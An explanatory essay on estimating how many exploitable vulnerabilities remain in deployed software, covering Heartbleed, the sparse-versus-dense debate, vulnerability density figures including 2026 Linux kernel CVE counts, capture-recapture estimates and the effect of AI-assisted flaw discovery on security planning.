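# How many exploitable flaws deployed software contains, and what AI-assisted exploit discovery means for security planning

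## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the question of whether flaws are rare or plentiful

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break a security rule the system should enforce. The rule might be that only the account holder can read a mailbox, or that a stranger cannot run commands on a hospital's server. An exploit is a working method or program that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain something the attacker should not have. Many vulnerabilities never have an exploit, because nobody tries to write one or because the flaw is too hard to use.

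Programmers create most vulnerabilities by accident. Researchers, criminals and intelligence agencies search for them, and software makers fix the ones they hear about. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in any large program, so people who rely on the program have to guess how many remain and how much work it would take to find the next one. Until recently, few people had the skill to do that work. AI systems now do a good share of it, which makes the guess a practical concern for anyone planning a computer system's defence.

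Whether something counts as a flaw depends on the rules for how a system may be used. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, defines a vulnerability in the usual way, as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware whose exploitation harms confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the system works when people need it). To apply this definition, someone has to decide who may read what. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, gives the example of a server that looks up internet addresses. Answering strangers is a vulnerability if the owner set the server up for one office, but not if the owner runs it as a public service. So no count of vulnerabilities is quite independent of people's intentions, though many cases, such as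 a flaw that leaks secret keys, are beyond dispute.

### A missing length check

Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in April 2014, was caused by one missing comparison in OpenSSL, a free library that many of the web's servers use to encrypt their connections. The encryption protocol, TLS, has a minor feature called the heartbeat, in which one computer sends a short message and the other sends the same content back to show that it is still there. A heartbeat request consists of one byte for the type of message, two bytes that state the length of the content, the content itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014, *The Matter of Heartbleed*).

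Suppose an honest sender transmits the five letters "hello". The length field holds the number 5, the whole message is 1 + 2 + 5 + 16 = 24 bytes, and the server copies five bytes into its reply. An attacker sends the same message but puts 10,000 in the length field. OpenSSL's code never compared that number with the size of the message it received, so it copied 10,000 bytes, starting at the "h". The reply contained "hello" and the next 9,995 bytes in the server's memory, and the attacker could repeat the request. The two-byte length field can hold numbers up to 65,535, which is why OpenSSL's advisory (2014) put the leak at up to 64 kilobytes.

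*Attack of the week* (Green, 2014) lists what an attacker might find in that memory: passwords, the temporary keys that protect visitors' connections, and the server's long-term private key. With the private key, an attacker can impersonate the website and, in some configurations, decrypt traffic recorded earlier. The theft leaves no trace on the server.

The exploit here is a single message that states a false length, and few exploits are that easy. The fix was also small. *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, the version of the fix in BoringSSL, Google's variant of the library, adds 1 + 2 + the stated length + 16 and discards the message if the total exceeds the size of what arrived. For the attacker's message above, the total is 10,019 bytes but only 24 arrived, so the server sends nothing back.

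### The life of a vulnerability

Durumeric and colleagues assembled an unusually well-dated history of Heartbleed. A developer's heartbeat code, which contained the flaw, was added to OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and released publicly on 14 March 2012. Anyone could read the faulty lines for two years, since OpenSSL publishes its source code.

Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014. Someone who finds a flaw can report it to the software's maker, keep it secret, attack someone with it, or sell it to a government, a criminal or a company that trades in flaws (Schneier, 2014, *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*). Google patched its own servers the same day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. During those eleven days Heartbleed was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker. The term also covers a flaw that somebody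 attacks before a fix exists. On 2 April a Finnish firm, Codenomicon, found the same flaw independently, which the field calls rediscovery.

Durumeric and colleagues searched traffic recordings from four sites and found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed before it became public. This is reassuring, but four sites are too small a sample of the internet to rule out that someone had found the flaw earlier and kept quiet.

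OpenSSL disclosed the flaw on 7 April in an advisory, published together with a patch, a corrected version of the software. The flaw was also listed as CVE-2014-0160 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, these identifiers let people be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Authorised organisations, often the software makers themselves, assign the numbers.

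A patch protects nobody until users install it. Spring distinguishes a vulnerability in a product from its instances, the installed copies that contain it. In this case there was one vulnerability and a great many instances. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular were initially vulnerable. Attacks began within a day of disclosure and came from almost 700 sources. Within 48 hours the 500 biggest sites had all patched, but 11 percent of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Nearly two months later, 3 percent were. Since no one could tell whether a thief had already taken a server's key, Green advised operators to assume the key was stolen and replace their certificates, the documents that tie a key to a site. Of the sites still vulnerable after 48 hours, only a tenth replaced their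 certificates in the following month, and 14 percent of those kept the old key, which a thief might already have had.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Under CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a listed flaw must have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that someone has used it in a real attack, and a clear remedy. A failed attack counts, even one against a decoy machine, but a researcher's demonstration program does not. Chauvin (2026), in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, reports that about 48,000 vulnerabilities were published in 2025, while CISA added about 240 to its list that year, or one for every 200 published. Roughly 4,000 of the year's vulnerabilities had the top severity rating, so severity alone does not explain the gap, which Chauvin attributes mostly to attackers'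 lack of time. That is plausible, but the list can include only flaws whose exploitation somebody noticed, so the true number of exploited flaws must be higher.

### Sparse or dense

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, published his essay a month after Heartbleed, when people were debating whether the National Security Agency should report the flaws it finds to software makers or keep them for spying. Americans and their adversaries run the same software, so the agency cannot fix a flaw for one and leave it open for the other. Schneier thought the answer depended on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, every fix removes a real share of the danger, and defenders can hope to find most of them. If they are plentiful, the two sides will mostly find different flaws, and an attacker who loses one will use another.

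How much a defender's fixes set back an attacker depends on how many vulnerabilities the program has. Suppose it has 100, and a defender and an attacker each find 50 of them, independently and at random. On average, the defender will also find 25 of the attacker's 50, so the defender's fixes will eliminate half of what the attacker has. If the program has 10,000 vulnerabilities and each side still finds 50, the expected overlap is only 0.25, so the defender's 50 fixes will probably eliminate none of the attacker's vulnerabilities.

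The weakness of that calculation is its assumption that both sides find flaws at random. Schneier thought that vulnerabilities seem to be plentiful but are "not uniformly distributed", because some are much easier to find than others. Suppose 60 of the 10,000 are easy and each side finds its 50 among those. The two sides would then have about 42 flaws in common, and fixing would be worthwhile again, at least until somebody learned to find the harder ones. Schneier's evidence was Heartbleed, which went unnoticed for two years until two parties found it within, he wrote, two days of each other. By the dates above, the gap was twelve days, which is still remarkably close, though a single coincidence is weak evidence. Schneier concluded that the government should lean towards disclosure, and that tools and coding practices that eliminate whole classes of easy flaws improve security a great deal.

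Dan Geer, then the security chief of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, was more hopeful that vulnerabilities were scarce. *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (Geer, 2014), his speech to the Black Hat security conference that August, proposed that the US government buy the world's vulnerabilities at ten times any competing bid and publish every one. The prices would draw more people into the search, and publication would make other countries' secret stockpiles worthless. A seller who refused to deal with Americans would risk someone else finding the same flaw and selling it first. The plan works if vulnerabilities are sparse or "even merely numerous", as Geer believed they were. He acknowledged that if they are dense, taxpayers and software makers would pay for endless repairs and end up no safer.

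Geer offered no count to support this belief. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) was still asking for someone to measure how common flaws are, using the methods biologists use to count frogs in a pond. The speech also included a reservation that is still relevant. Software written by machines would contain flaws introduced by machines, and Geer could not say which way that would shift the analysis.

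In *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, a mailing-list reply to Geer, the security consultant Dan Guido (2014) argued that the question was badly put, and that a program's architecture determines how many bugs it has. Guido's examples of software with sparse flaws were OpenSSH, which lets administrators log in to distant machines, and the mail server qmail, both of which change slowly and follow settled specifications. The examples of software with dense flaws were document readers and the JavaScript interpreters inside web browsers. Browser makers compete on the interpreter's speed and sometimes rewrite it several times a year, so they probably introduce new bugs about as fast as they remove old ones. As a rough test, Guido suggested that a product is dense with flaws if its maker can buy them for $500 apiece and still patches more than ten every month. On this view, Geer's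 plan to buy flaws would achieve little for dense software, and for sparse software the money would be better spent on improving the design.

Robert Graham (2016) reached a similar position by a different argument on the blog *Errata Security*, offering a third option: "vulns are sparse, but code is dense." In a few heavily studied programs, such as OpenSSL and the Chrome browser, researchers have found and fixed so many flaws that each further fix matters. But the world's code as a whole is enormous and grows faster than anyone can examine it, so fixing a flaw in one internet-connected gadget makes no real difference to the total. As evidence, Graham noted that a hacker could by then earn a million dollars for a way into an iPhone, whereas Windows flaws had been easy to find fifteen years earlier. This evidence is indirect, because a price also reflects demand and the labour of building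 the exploit. Still, Graham's answer fits Guido's examples best of the three, and it changes the question from how many flaws software has to how thoroughly people have examined a particular program. OpenSSL also shows that people can rely on a program far more than they examine it. In 2014 it was already among the most important libraries in the world, yet Green described its team as surprisingly small and working for essentially no pay.

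Spring (2023) argues that there are always more vulnerabilities to find. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as freedom from vulnerabilities. The theorem rules out a tool that could certify all software, but it does not show that any particular program contains another flaw, let alone that an attacker could find one in reasonable time. Spring's practical advice does not depend on the theorem. If few undiscovered vulnerabilities remain, it makes sense to invest in finding and removing them. If the number is large and will stay large, the money should go into installing patches quickly and into systems that keep working when a part of them fails.

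### Scarce attention

Nearly everything these writers knew about how plentiful flaws are came from what skilled people, with some help from automated tools, had found. There were few such people, and they chose their targets. Thomas and Erin Ptacek (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, recall elite researchers mastering the internal details of font-drawing code, not because it interested them but because it gave them a way into web browsers. The best attackers favoured browsers, which were valuable and brought prestige, and mostly left alone routers, printers and the databases of regional hospitals, which offered neither. The Ptaceks argue that this software was protected in good part by "a scarcity of elite attention", and that every organisation running it had tacitly factored this into its estimate of risk.

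Chauvin describes the same condition in terms of sparse sampling. Attackers and defenders each examined a small part of the available code, they seldom found the same flaws, and no one had ever searched most codebases for vulnerabilities. An obscure product may therefore have no reported vulnerabilities only because nobody has looked for them.

AI makes expert attention easier to get for both attackers and defenders, and who gains more depends on whether flaws are rare or plentiful. A defender with enough machine labour might find nearly all the flaws before an attacker does if there are few of them. If flaws are plentiful, attackers gain new ones to exploit in software they used to ignore, much of which is hard to repair. For some of it, as the Ptaceks point out, a technician has to drive to the site and press a button. In an April 2026 essay, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*,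 Schneier adds that many such devices have no security team behind them and that some cannot be patched at all. Twelve years after first asking how plentiful vulnerabilities are, Schneier still lists the answer as unknown.

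## Counting known vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code

The simplest way to measure how common flaws are is to divide the number of vulnerabilities reported in a program by the length of its source code in thousands of lines (KLOC). A program of 2 million lines with 30 reported vulnerabilities has a known vulnerability density of 30 / 2,000 = 0.015 per KLOC, or about one for every 67,000 lines.

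Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya, computer scientists at Colorado State University, gave the measure its standard form. Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray (2005), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems*, modelled it on defect density, an older measure that counts all bugs per KLOC, most of them useless to an attacker. If a program has S thousand lines and contains V vulnerabilities, of which people have reported V_K, then:

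- true density = V / S
- known density = V_K / S
- residual density = (V − V_K) / S

Anyone can look up the known density. The residual density covers the flaws that could still surprise a defender, and nobody can observe it directly. Alhazmi and colleagues worked out the known density of seven operating systems as of early 2005:

| Operating system | Released | Lines of code (millions) | Known vulnerabilities | Per KLOC | Share of known defects |
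|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 | 1995 | 15 | 50 | 0.0033 | 1.00% |
| Windows NT 4.0 | 1996 | 16 | 179 | 0.0112 | 1.79% |
| Windows 98 | 1998 | 18 | 66 | 0.0037 | 0.66% |
| Windows 2000 | 2000 | 35 | 170 | 0.0049 | 0.27% |
| Red Hat Linux 6.2 | 2000 | 17 | 118 | 0.0069 | 5.63% |
| Red Hat Linux 7.1 | 2001 | 30 | 164 | 0.0055 | 4.34% |
| Windows XP | 2001 | 40 | 88 | 0.0022 | 0.08% |

The densities range from one vulnerability per 450,000 lines to one per 90,000. Windows NT 4.0 has about three times the density of Windows 95 and 98, and Alhazmi and colleagues offer two explanations. NT was a server system, so more of its code handled requests from outside, and people had probably also tested it harder. The figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the software itself and how much from the testing.

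Windows XP has the lowest known density because it was the newest system and people had not yet found many of its flaws. The researchers expected its count to climb. According to Colorado State University (2006), XP's known vulnerabilities rose from 88 in January 2005 to 173 by the middle of 2006, or 0.0043 per thousand lines of code. Unless patches introduced some of the new ones, XP already contained at least 85 unreported vulnerabilities in January 2005, nearly as many as had been reported. Known density is therefore a lower bound on true density, and for a new product it can be far below the true figure.

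Old products have a similar problem. Reports of flaws in Windows 98 slowed for a while, then picked up again when XP came out, because the two systems shared code and people searching XP found flaws that had been in Windows 98 all along.

### Bugs and vulnerabilities

Much higher densities than these circulate, but many of them count bugs of every kind, not only vulnerabilities. The best-known series came from Coverity, a company that sold a static analysis tool, which examines source code for suspicious patterns without running it. According to SecurityWeek, Coverity's 2012 report found 0.69 defects per KLOC in 68 million lines of open-source code and 0.68 in 381 million lines of proprietary code, against an accepted industry standard of 1. Those figures are 60 to 300 times the vulnerability densities in the table above.

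Defect density also depends on who or what counts the defects. In 2004 Coverity found 985 bugs in 5.7 million lines of the Linux kernel, or 0.17 per KLOC. A press story circulated by the mailing list Information Security News compared this with a figure of 20 to 30 bugs per KLOC for typical commercial software, and presented Linux as far more secure. But the commercial figure was an estimate that covered a much wider class of bugs than Coverity's tool could detect. When Coverity ran its tool on both kinds of code, the difference almost disappeared.

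In the 2012 scan, the Linux kernel had a defect density of 0.59, more than three times its 2004 figure. The kernel may have become worse, but Coverity also kept adding checks to the tool, which can raise a program's defect density even if its code hasn't changed. After Heartbleed, for example, the OpenSSL team used an updated version of the tool to look for the same mistake elsewhere in its code, as the project's co-founder Tim Hudson recalls in Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015).

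A low density of bugs does not guarantee a low density of vulnerabilities. In the 2014 figures, open-source code had fewer defects than commercial code, 0.61 per thousand lines against 0.76. Synopsys, which had by then bought Coverity, also counted the most common kinds of web security flaw in Java projects. Open-source projects had 8.61 of these flaws per 100,000 lines, about fifteen times the 0.56 in commercial projects. The two comparisons cover different sets of programs, so they do not strictly conflict, but the overall defect densities would have been a poor guide to the density of security flaws.

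In *Curves of Error* (2019), Dan Geer roughly estimated what share of software flaws are vulnerabilities. His plan to buy up the world's vulnerabilities depended on their being scarce. Veracode, which scans its customers' software for security flaws, was finding 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. Geer assumed 40 flaws of all kinds per thousand lines, within an old rule of thumb of 25 to 50. Dividing 0.1 by 40 gives 0.25 percent, or about one vulnerability in every 400 flaws. Geer rounded this up to 1 percent to be cautious.

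The result depends almost entirely on the assumed figure of 40. If Coverity's 0.69 were used instead, one flaw in seven would be a vulnerability. Alhazmi and colleagues concluded that the share is often between 1 and 5 percent, but only three of the seven systems they studied fall in that range, and their bug total for Windows XP was for a test version. None of these ratios can be relied on as a constant for converting bugs into vulnerabilities.

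### The Linux kernel in 2026

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers and every Android phone, is a good current example because its developers publish both the code and the list of flaws they fix. In August 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, posted a chart of the CVEs fixed in each release. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) gives about 500 for much of the 6.x series, over 1,000 for Linux 7.0 and over 1,500 for 7.2. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*, citing the same chart, gives nearly 2,000 for 7.2.

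For the size, Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) quotes a count by the news site Phoronix: 41.6 million lines for Linux 7.4, of which 31.4 million are code and the rest are comments or blank. The kernel grew by only about 3 percent between 7.2 and 7.4, so combining the two releases does little harm:

2,000 / 31,418 = 0.064 vulnerabilities per KLOC

With 1,500 CVEs, the density is 0.048 per thousand lines. Either way, a single release, which takes about two months to develop, has at least four times the density that Windows NT 4.0 reached in more than eight years.

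People now search for flaws much harder than they did in the 1990s, which is one reason not to conclude that Linux is worse than the Windows of that decade. The Linux kernel received about 2,309 CVEs in the first half of 2026, according to OpenNET (2026). By 30 November the year's total was 9,787, compared with 2,667 for all of 2025, as Rupture Brief Tech's *Phoronix Reads Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (2026) reports from Kroah-Hartman's own table. The monthly rate therefore rose from roughly 385 in the first half of the year to roughly 1,500 after June, while the code grew by a few percent. Tom's Hardware attributes the rise mainly to people searching the kernel with AI tools, which is very likely right, although Kroah-Hartman's table does not record how anyone found each flaw.

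The result also depends on the period chosen. The Hacker News' *Linux Issues 2,300+ CVE Notices in 2 Weeks* (2026) counted 2,306 new kernel CVEs between 24 November and 7 December, or 0.073 per KLOC. That is more than for the whole of release 7.2. The kernel team publishes its CVEs in batches, and about 97 percent of the fortnight's notices went out on three days.

All these CVEs describe flaws that the developers had already fixed. A high count could mean that the kernel had many flaws, that it now has fewer, or both, and the density alone doesn't show which.

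### What earns a CVE

Software makers differ in what they count as a vulnerability, and the Linux kernel team counts more than most. *CVEs*, a page of the kernel documentation, explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable because the kernel sits beneath everything else on the machine. When the developers fix a bug, they often cannot tell whether an attacker could have used it. They are therefore, in their words, "overly cautious" and assign a CVE to any fix they identify as a potential security issue, even if nobody has shown that the bug can be exploited.

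This practice has annoyed people who have to act on the list. When the team published 432 CVEs in two days in July 2026, Schaumann (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, complained to a security mailing list about the "onslaught". In reply, Peter Gutmann (2026) asked whether the team was engaged in "malicious compliance", that is, obeying the rules in a way that defeats their purpose. The team does follow the rules, though, because the CVE Program defines a vulnerability broadly, as SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) points out. A loss of availability is enough, so many ordinary crashes qualify. The developers' argument is also reasonable, since proving that a bug is harmless can take far longer than fixing it. But a density calculated from their list counts possible vulnerabilities, so it should not be compared with one calculated from a list of confirmed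 ones.

The same rules can also leave flaws out of the count. The kernel team assigns no CVE to a flaw that exists only in versions it no longer supports, and many old devices still run such versions. The team warns users that it sometimes misses security fixes, so a change without a CVE may still fix a security flaw.

Browser CVE counts depend partly on how vendors group flaws. According to OpenNET, Chrome had 1,584 CVEs and Firefox had 255 in the first half of 2026. Chrome, like the kernel, has tens of millions of lines of code, so its density for those six months was probably of the same order as the kernel's 0.07. Firefox appears to have had far fewer flaws, but Mozilla, its maker, sometimes groups many flaws under one CVE. Two of the 255 CVEs covered 155 and 110 flaws. Counting those flaws separately raises Firefox's total to at least 518, which doubles its density.

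Counts for the whole software industry have the same weakness. Geer calls a jump in the number of CVEs in 2017 an artefact, caused mostly by embarrassing congressional hearings the year before. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of new CVEs in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The kernel team alone accounts for roughly a tenth of them, so a change in its rules could visibly move the worldwide total.

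### Lines that no attacker can reach

Lines of code are easier to count than flaws, though people disagree about the line count too. OSTechNix found that cloc, a popular line-counting program, misses about 2.2 million lines of the kernel because it does not recognise one type of file that describes hardware. Counting every line of every file, including blank lines and comments, gives 43.2 million lines, which lowers the density of release 7.2 from 0.064 to 0.046 known vulnerabilities per thousand lines.

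A larger problem is that many lines have little to do with security. 凤凰网's *Linux 7.3-rc1代码逼近4100万行* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the kernel's driver for AMD graphics chips at 6.52 million lines, 16 percent of the total. Much of the driver consists of lists of definitions, with a line for each hardware register and each field within a register. Each new chip adds another list, which lowers the kernel's vulnerability density even though nobody has fixed anything. A server without an AMD graphics chip does not need the driver. The kernel developers note that any one system uses only a small part of the code, so large numbers of CVEs do not apply to it.

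Windows 2000 had 170 known vulnerabilities and NT 4.0 had 179, but Windows 2000 had more than twice as much code, so its density was less than half as high. Much of the added code did not deal with access from outside, according to Alhazmi and colleagues. Despite the lower density, an attacker would have had about as many known flaws to choose from in Windows 2000 as in NT 4.0. Geer advises depending less on a product the more software it contains.

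### How unevenly flaws are spread

Flaws cluster in parts of the code, which makes an average density less useful. In Red Hat's commercial version of the Linux kernel, 13 percent of the files contained about 69 percent of the known vulnerabilities. In a program with the same concentration, files of equal length and an average density of 0.06 per KLOC, the density would be 0.32 in the most affected 13 percent of files and 0.02 in the rest, a fifteenfold difference. Some of this clustering may occur because people searching for flaws tend to return to places where they or others have already found some.

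Vulnerability density also varies by programming language. Among open-source web applications in 2006, those written in PHP had 6.25 vulnerabilities of four common types per thousand lines of code, and those written in Java had 1.15. Two years later the figures were 2.36 and 0.63, partly because the programs had grown. Density varied more between individual projects than between the two languages, so a buyer can't infer much about a program's density from its language.

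Developers have had longer to find the mistakes in old code, and in the operating system OpenBSD the density of reported vulnerabilities ranged from 0 to 0.033 per thousand lines. But old code that few people use may have gone years without careful review. Phoronix, as quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), found that many of the Linux kernel's new CVEs were low-priority flaws in old or obscure drivers, often with minimal impact.

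Flaws in heavily used code can also go unnoticed for years, as Heartbleed did. One flaw in the kernel's December batch dates from April 2017, when a developer added a shortcut to the code that lets programs claim a network port, the numbered address at which a service receives connections. The shortcut skipped part of a check, so an ordinary user of a shared machine could take over the port of certain services and receive the connections meant for them. The Hacker News reports that the researcher Juan Agustin Niccolini found the flaw on 6 November 2026. For the nine years before that, the kernel's known vulnerability density did not include it.

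## Estimating the vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet

Known density leaves out the flaws that nobody has reported. One way to estimate how many of those a program contains is to search it twice and see how far the two sets of results overlap. Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count animals they can't see all at once. Geer proposed borrowing it for software, where it would work like this:

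1. One team searches the program and finds n₁ flaws.
2. Another team, which has not seen those results, searches the same program and finds n₂.
3. The teams compare their lists and count the m flaws that appear on both.
4. The second team found a share m/n₁ of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all N flaws in the program, then n₂/N = m/n₁, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one team finds 60 flaws and another finds 50, with 15 in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so its 50 are probably about a quarter of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 200. Together the teams found 95 (60 + 50 − 15), which leaves about 105 that neither has found.

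The estimate is unreliable when the overlap is small. In Geer's example, a biologist marks 41 frogs, later catches 62 and finds marks on 6 of them, which gives 41 × 62 / 6 = 424 frogs in the pond. Finding 5 marked frogs would have given 508, and finding 7 would have given 363. Geer recommends a corrected formula, ((n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1)) − 1, which gives 377.

Geer's other method removes each catch from the pond, much as a patch removes a flaw from a program. Suppose two hunts of equal length catch 78 frogs and then 57. The catch fell by 21, or 27 percent, so the first hunt presumably removed 27 percent of the frogs. Since that hunt caught 78, the pond started with about 290. The general formula is N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂), where N is the estimated starting population and n₁ and n₂ are the first and second catches.

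This estimate becomes unstable when the second search finds nearly as many flaws as the first. In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a post for the bug-bounty company HackerOne, Aggarwal and Singh imagine an AI system that finds 800 flaws and then 720, which implies a total of 8,000. If the second search found 760, the total would be 16,000, and if it found 800, the formula would give no answer. If the second search finds more than the first, the formula gives a negative number of flaws. This can happen with real data, since the monthly number of new Linux kernel CVEs roughly quadrupled during 2026. The method requires equal effort in each search, and the kernel data did not meet that condition.

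### Easy flaws and specialist searchers

Capture-recapture assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In the earlier example of a program with 10,000 flaws, 60 of them easy to find, two searchers each find 50 of the easy ones and have about 42 in common. The estimate is 50 × 50 / 42, or about 60, which is the right number of easy flaws but leaves out the other 9,940.

Teams that specialize in different kinds of flaws cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If one team looks mostly for memory errors and the other for mistakes in the login code, they might again find 60 and 50 flaws but have only 3 in common. The estimate then rises from 200 to 1,000, although the program is the same.

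With AI scanners, the estimate can easily come out too low. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran 24 scanner configurations twice each and found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best configuration, which used the model GLM-5.3, found 160 in its two runs. Depending on the model, between 35 and 83 percent of the flaws found in either run turned up in both. The lowest overlap gives the highest estimate. At 35 percent, 56 of the 160 flaws would have turned up in both runs, each run would have found about 108, and the estimate would be 108 × 108 / 56 = 208. Someone with only that model would therefore have estimated at most 208 flaws in code where all the configurations together found 265.

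The removal method would have done worse on the results of *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), which had several AI models search 12 pieces of compiled Windows code. In three successive stretches of equal length, the model Grok found 18, 6 and 1 new bugs. The first two counts give an estimate of 18² / (18 − 6) = 27 bugs in total, which is close to the 25 that Grok found but far below the 116 that the strongest model found in the same code. The formula had estimated only how many bugs Grok could find. It would have failed even at that for the strongest model, which found 51, 22 and 43 new bugs in the three stretches. The estimate after two stretches would have been 90, well below the model's final total of 116.

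People's past searches can mislead in the same way. *What an LLM Can Find* (Paganini, 2026) describes GlobaLeaks, a whistleblowing platform that had undergone six professional audits in thirteen years before an AI-assisted review found 29 confirmed vulnerabilities. Some of them may be in code written after the last audit, but it is hard to believe that all of them are.

Users cannot tell from the result that an assumption has failed. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) demonstrated this on a different problem, counting the AI agent actions missing from every log. A master record supplied the true number, so Theodoro could check each estimate. When capture-recapture compared the agents' activity logs with the final state of the system they had worked on, its 95 percent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 live runs. Theodoro had excluded another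 23 runs, mostly because of timing faults. With only the two activity logs, which had lost records in the same outages, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number 19 percent of the time but was barely wider than before.

From these failures Theodoro derives six conditions for relying on such a count. Four of them carry over to software flaws:

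- The searchers must be able to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw.
- At least two searches must cover every part of the program.
- At least one search must work in a different way from the others.
- The flaws that the similar searches all miss must be no harder for the different one to find.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a flaw that several AI scanners have missed is probably subtle, and a human expert is likely to miss it too.

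Theodoro also cites VSAT, a 2026 method by Daishiro Hirashima that uses capture-recapture to estimate how complete an AI audit of a web application is. The AI examines the application through several "lenses", each counted as a separate search. If the same model supplies all the lenses, they share its blind spots, and the estimated total number of flaws will tend to be too low. If each lens is meant for a different type of flaw, the lists will hardly overlap, and the estimated total will be too high.

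Geer recounts a 1993 study in which Scott Vander Wiel and Lawrence Votta simulated reviews of software designs. They advised grouping errors that are about equally hard to find and making a separate estimate for each group. This works only if at least two reviewers have found some of the same errors in each group, so it cannot estimate the number of flaws that are too hard for any reviewer to find.

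### The chance that the next test finds something new

Another approach is to estimate how likely the next test is to reveal something new, rather than the total number of flaws. The statistician I. J. Good published the method and credited it to Alan Turing. If s kinds of thing appear exactly once in n observations, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about s/n.

The reason is that an observation picked at random from the n has an s/n chance of being the only one of its kind, in which case it would have been new to anyone who had seen only the others. The next observation has nearly the same chance of being new.

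The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied this estimate to fuzzing, the automated testing of a program with many generated inputs. He treats a fuzzing campaign like a biologist's survey of a forest, in which species seen only once suggest that others remain to be found. Suppose a fuzzer tries a million inputs and 50 of the program's behaviours occur exactly once. The chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. A developer can use this figure to decide when to stop the campaign.

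The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much an AI scan misses. Snyk (2026), a company that sells a code scanner, had an AI run each scan of its test code five times. Excluding findings that matched Snyk's own reference list, the AI reported 161 distinct flaws. Of these, 80 appeared in only one scan, 22 in all five, and the other 59 in two to four, so the scans produced between 308 and 426 such reports. That puts s/n between 19 and 26 percent, so about one in every four or five such reports from a sixth scan would describe something new, though some would probably be false alarms.

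*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the estimate to pre-release software testing. If testers send in 400 reports, and 8 defects appear in only one report each, then at most about 8/400 = 2 percent of users should encounter a defect that the test did not reveal. The method uses the defects reported once to represent the undiscovered ones. Some defects reported once are common ones that happened to turn up only once, so the estimate is too high on average, which is safer for a developer than an estimate that is too low.

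The estimate is at least as high as the true figure only on average. In one simulation, a program had 20 equally common defects and the developer received 25 reports. The estimate averaged 29.3 percent and the true figure averaged 27.7 percent, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53 percent of the runs. With 100 reports, that share rose to 89 percent. A developer with a few dozen reports therefore can't treat the estimate as a guaranteed upper limit.

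The bound also applies only to normal use of the software, and attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Ordinary software never sends a heartbeat message with a false length, so OpenSSL's users could have tested it for years without reporting Heartbleed. Their estimated risk of meeting an unknown defect might have been close to zero, while an attacker who knew about the flaw could have exploited it at will. Böhme's version has a similar limit, because it gives the chance that a particular fuzzer will find something new. Another tool, or a person who has read the code, may try inputs that the fuzzer would almost never generate.

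### How often two parties find the same flaw

A rediscovery rate measures how often real searchers find the same flaws. It matters most to people who keep a flaw secret, whether they work for an intelligence agency that wants to use it or are researchers waiting for the maker to fix it, because they need to know how soon somebody else will find it.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) describes a study by RAND, an American research organisation, of 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders rarely see such collections. The exploits came from a private research group that *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) treats as a stand-in for a nation-state. RAND examined how many of the underlying vulnerabilities had since become public. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that someone else would discover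 a given flaw was less than 1 percent within 90 days and 5.7 percent within a year, and 40 percent of the vulnerabilities became public over the whole period.

Researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that this practice assumes nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. By RAND's figures, that assumption was reasonable.

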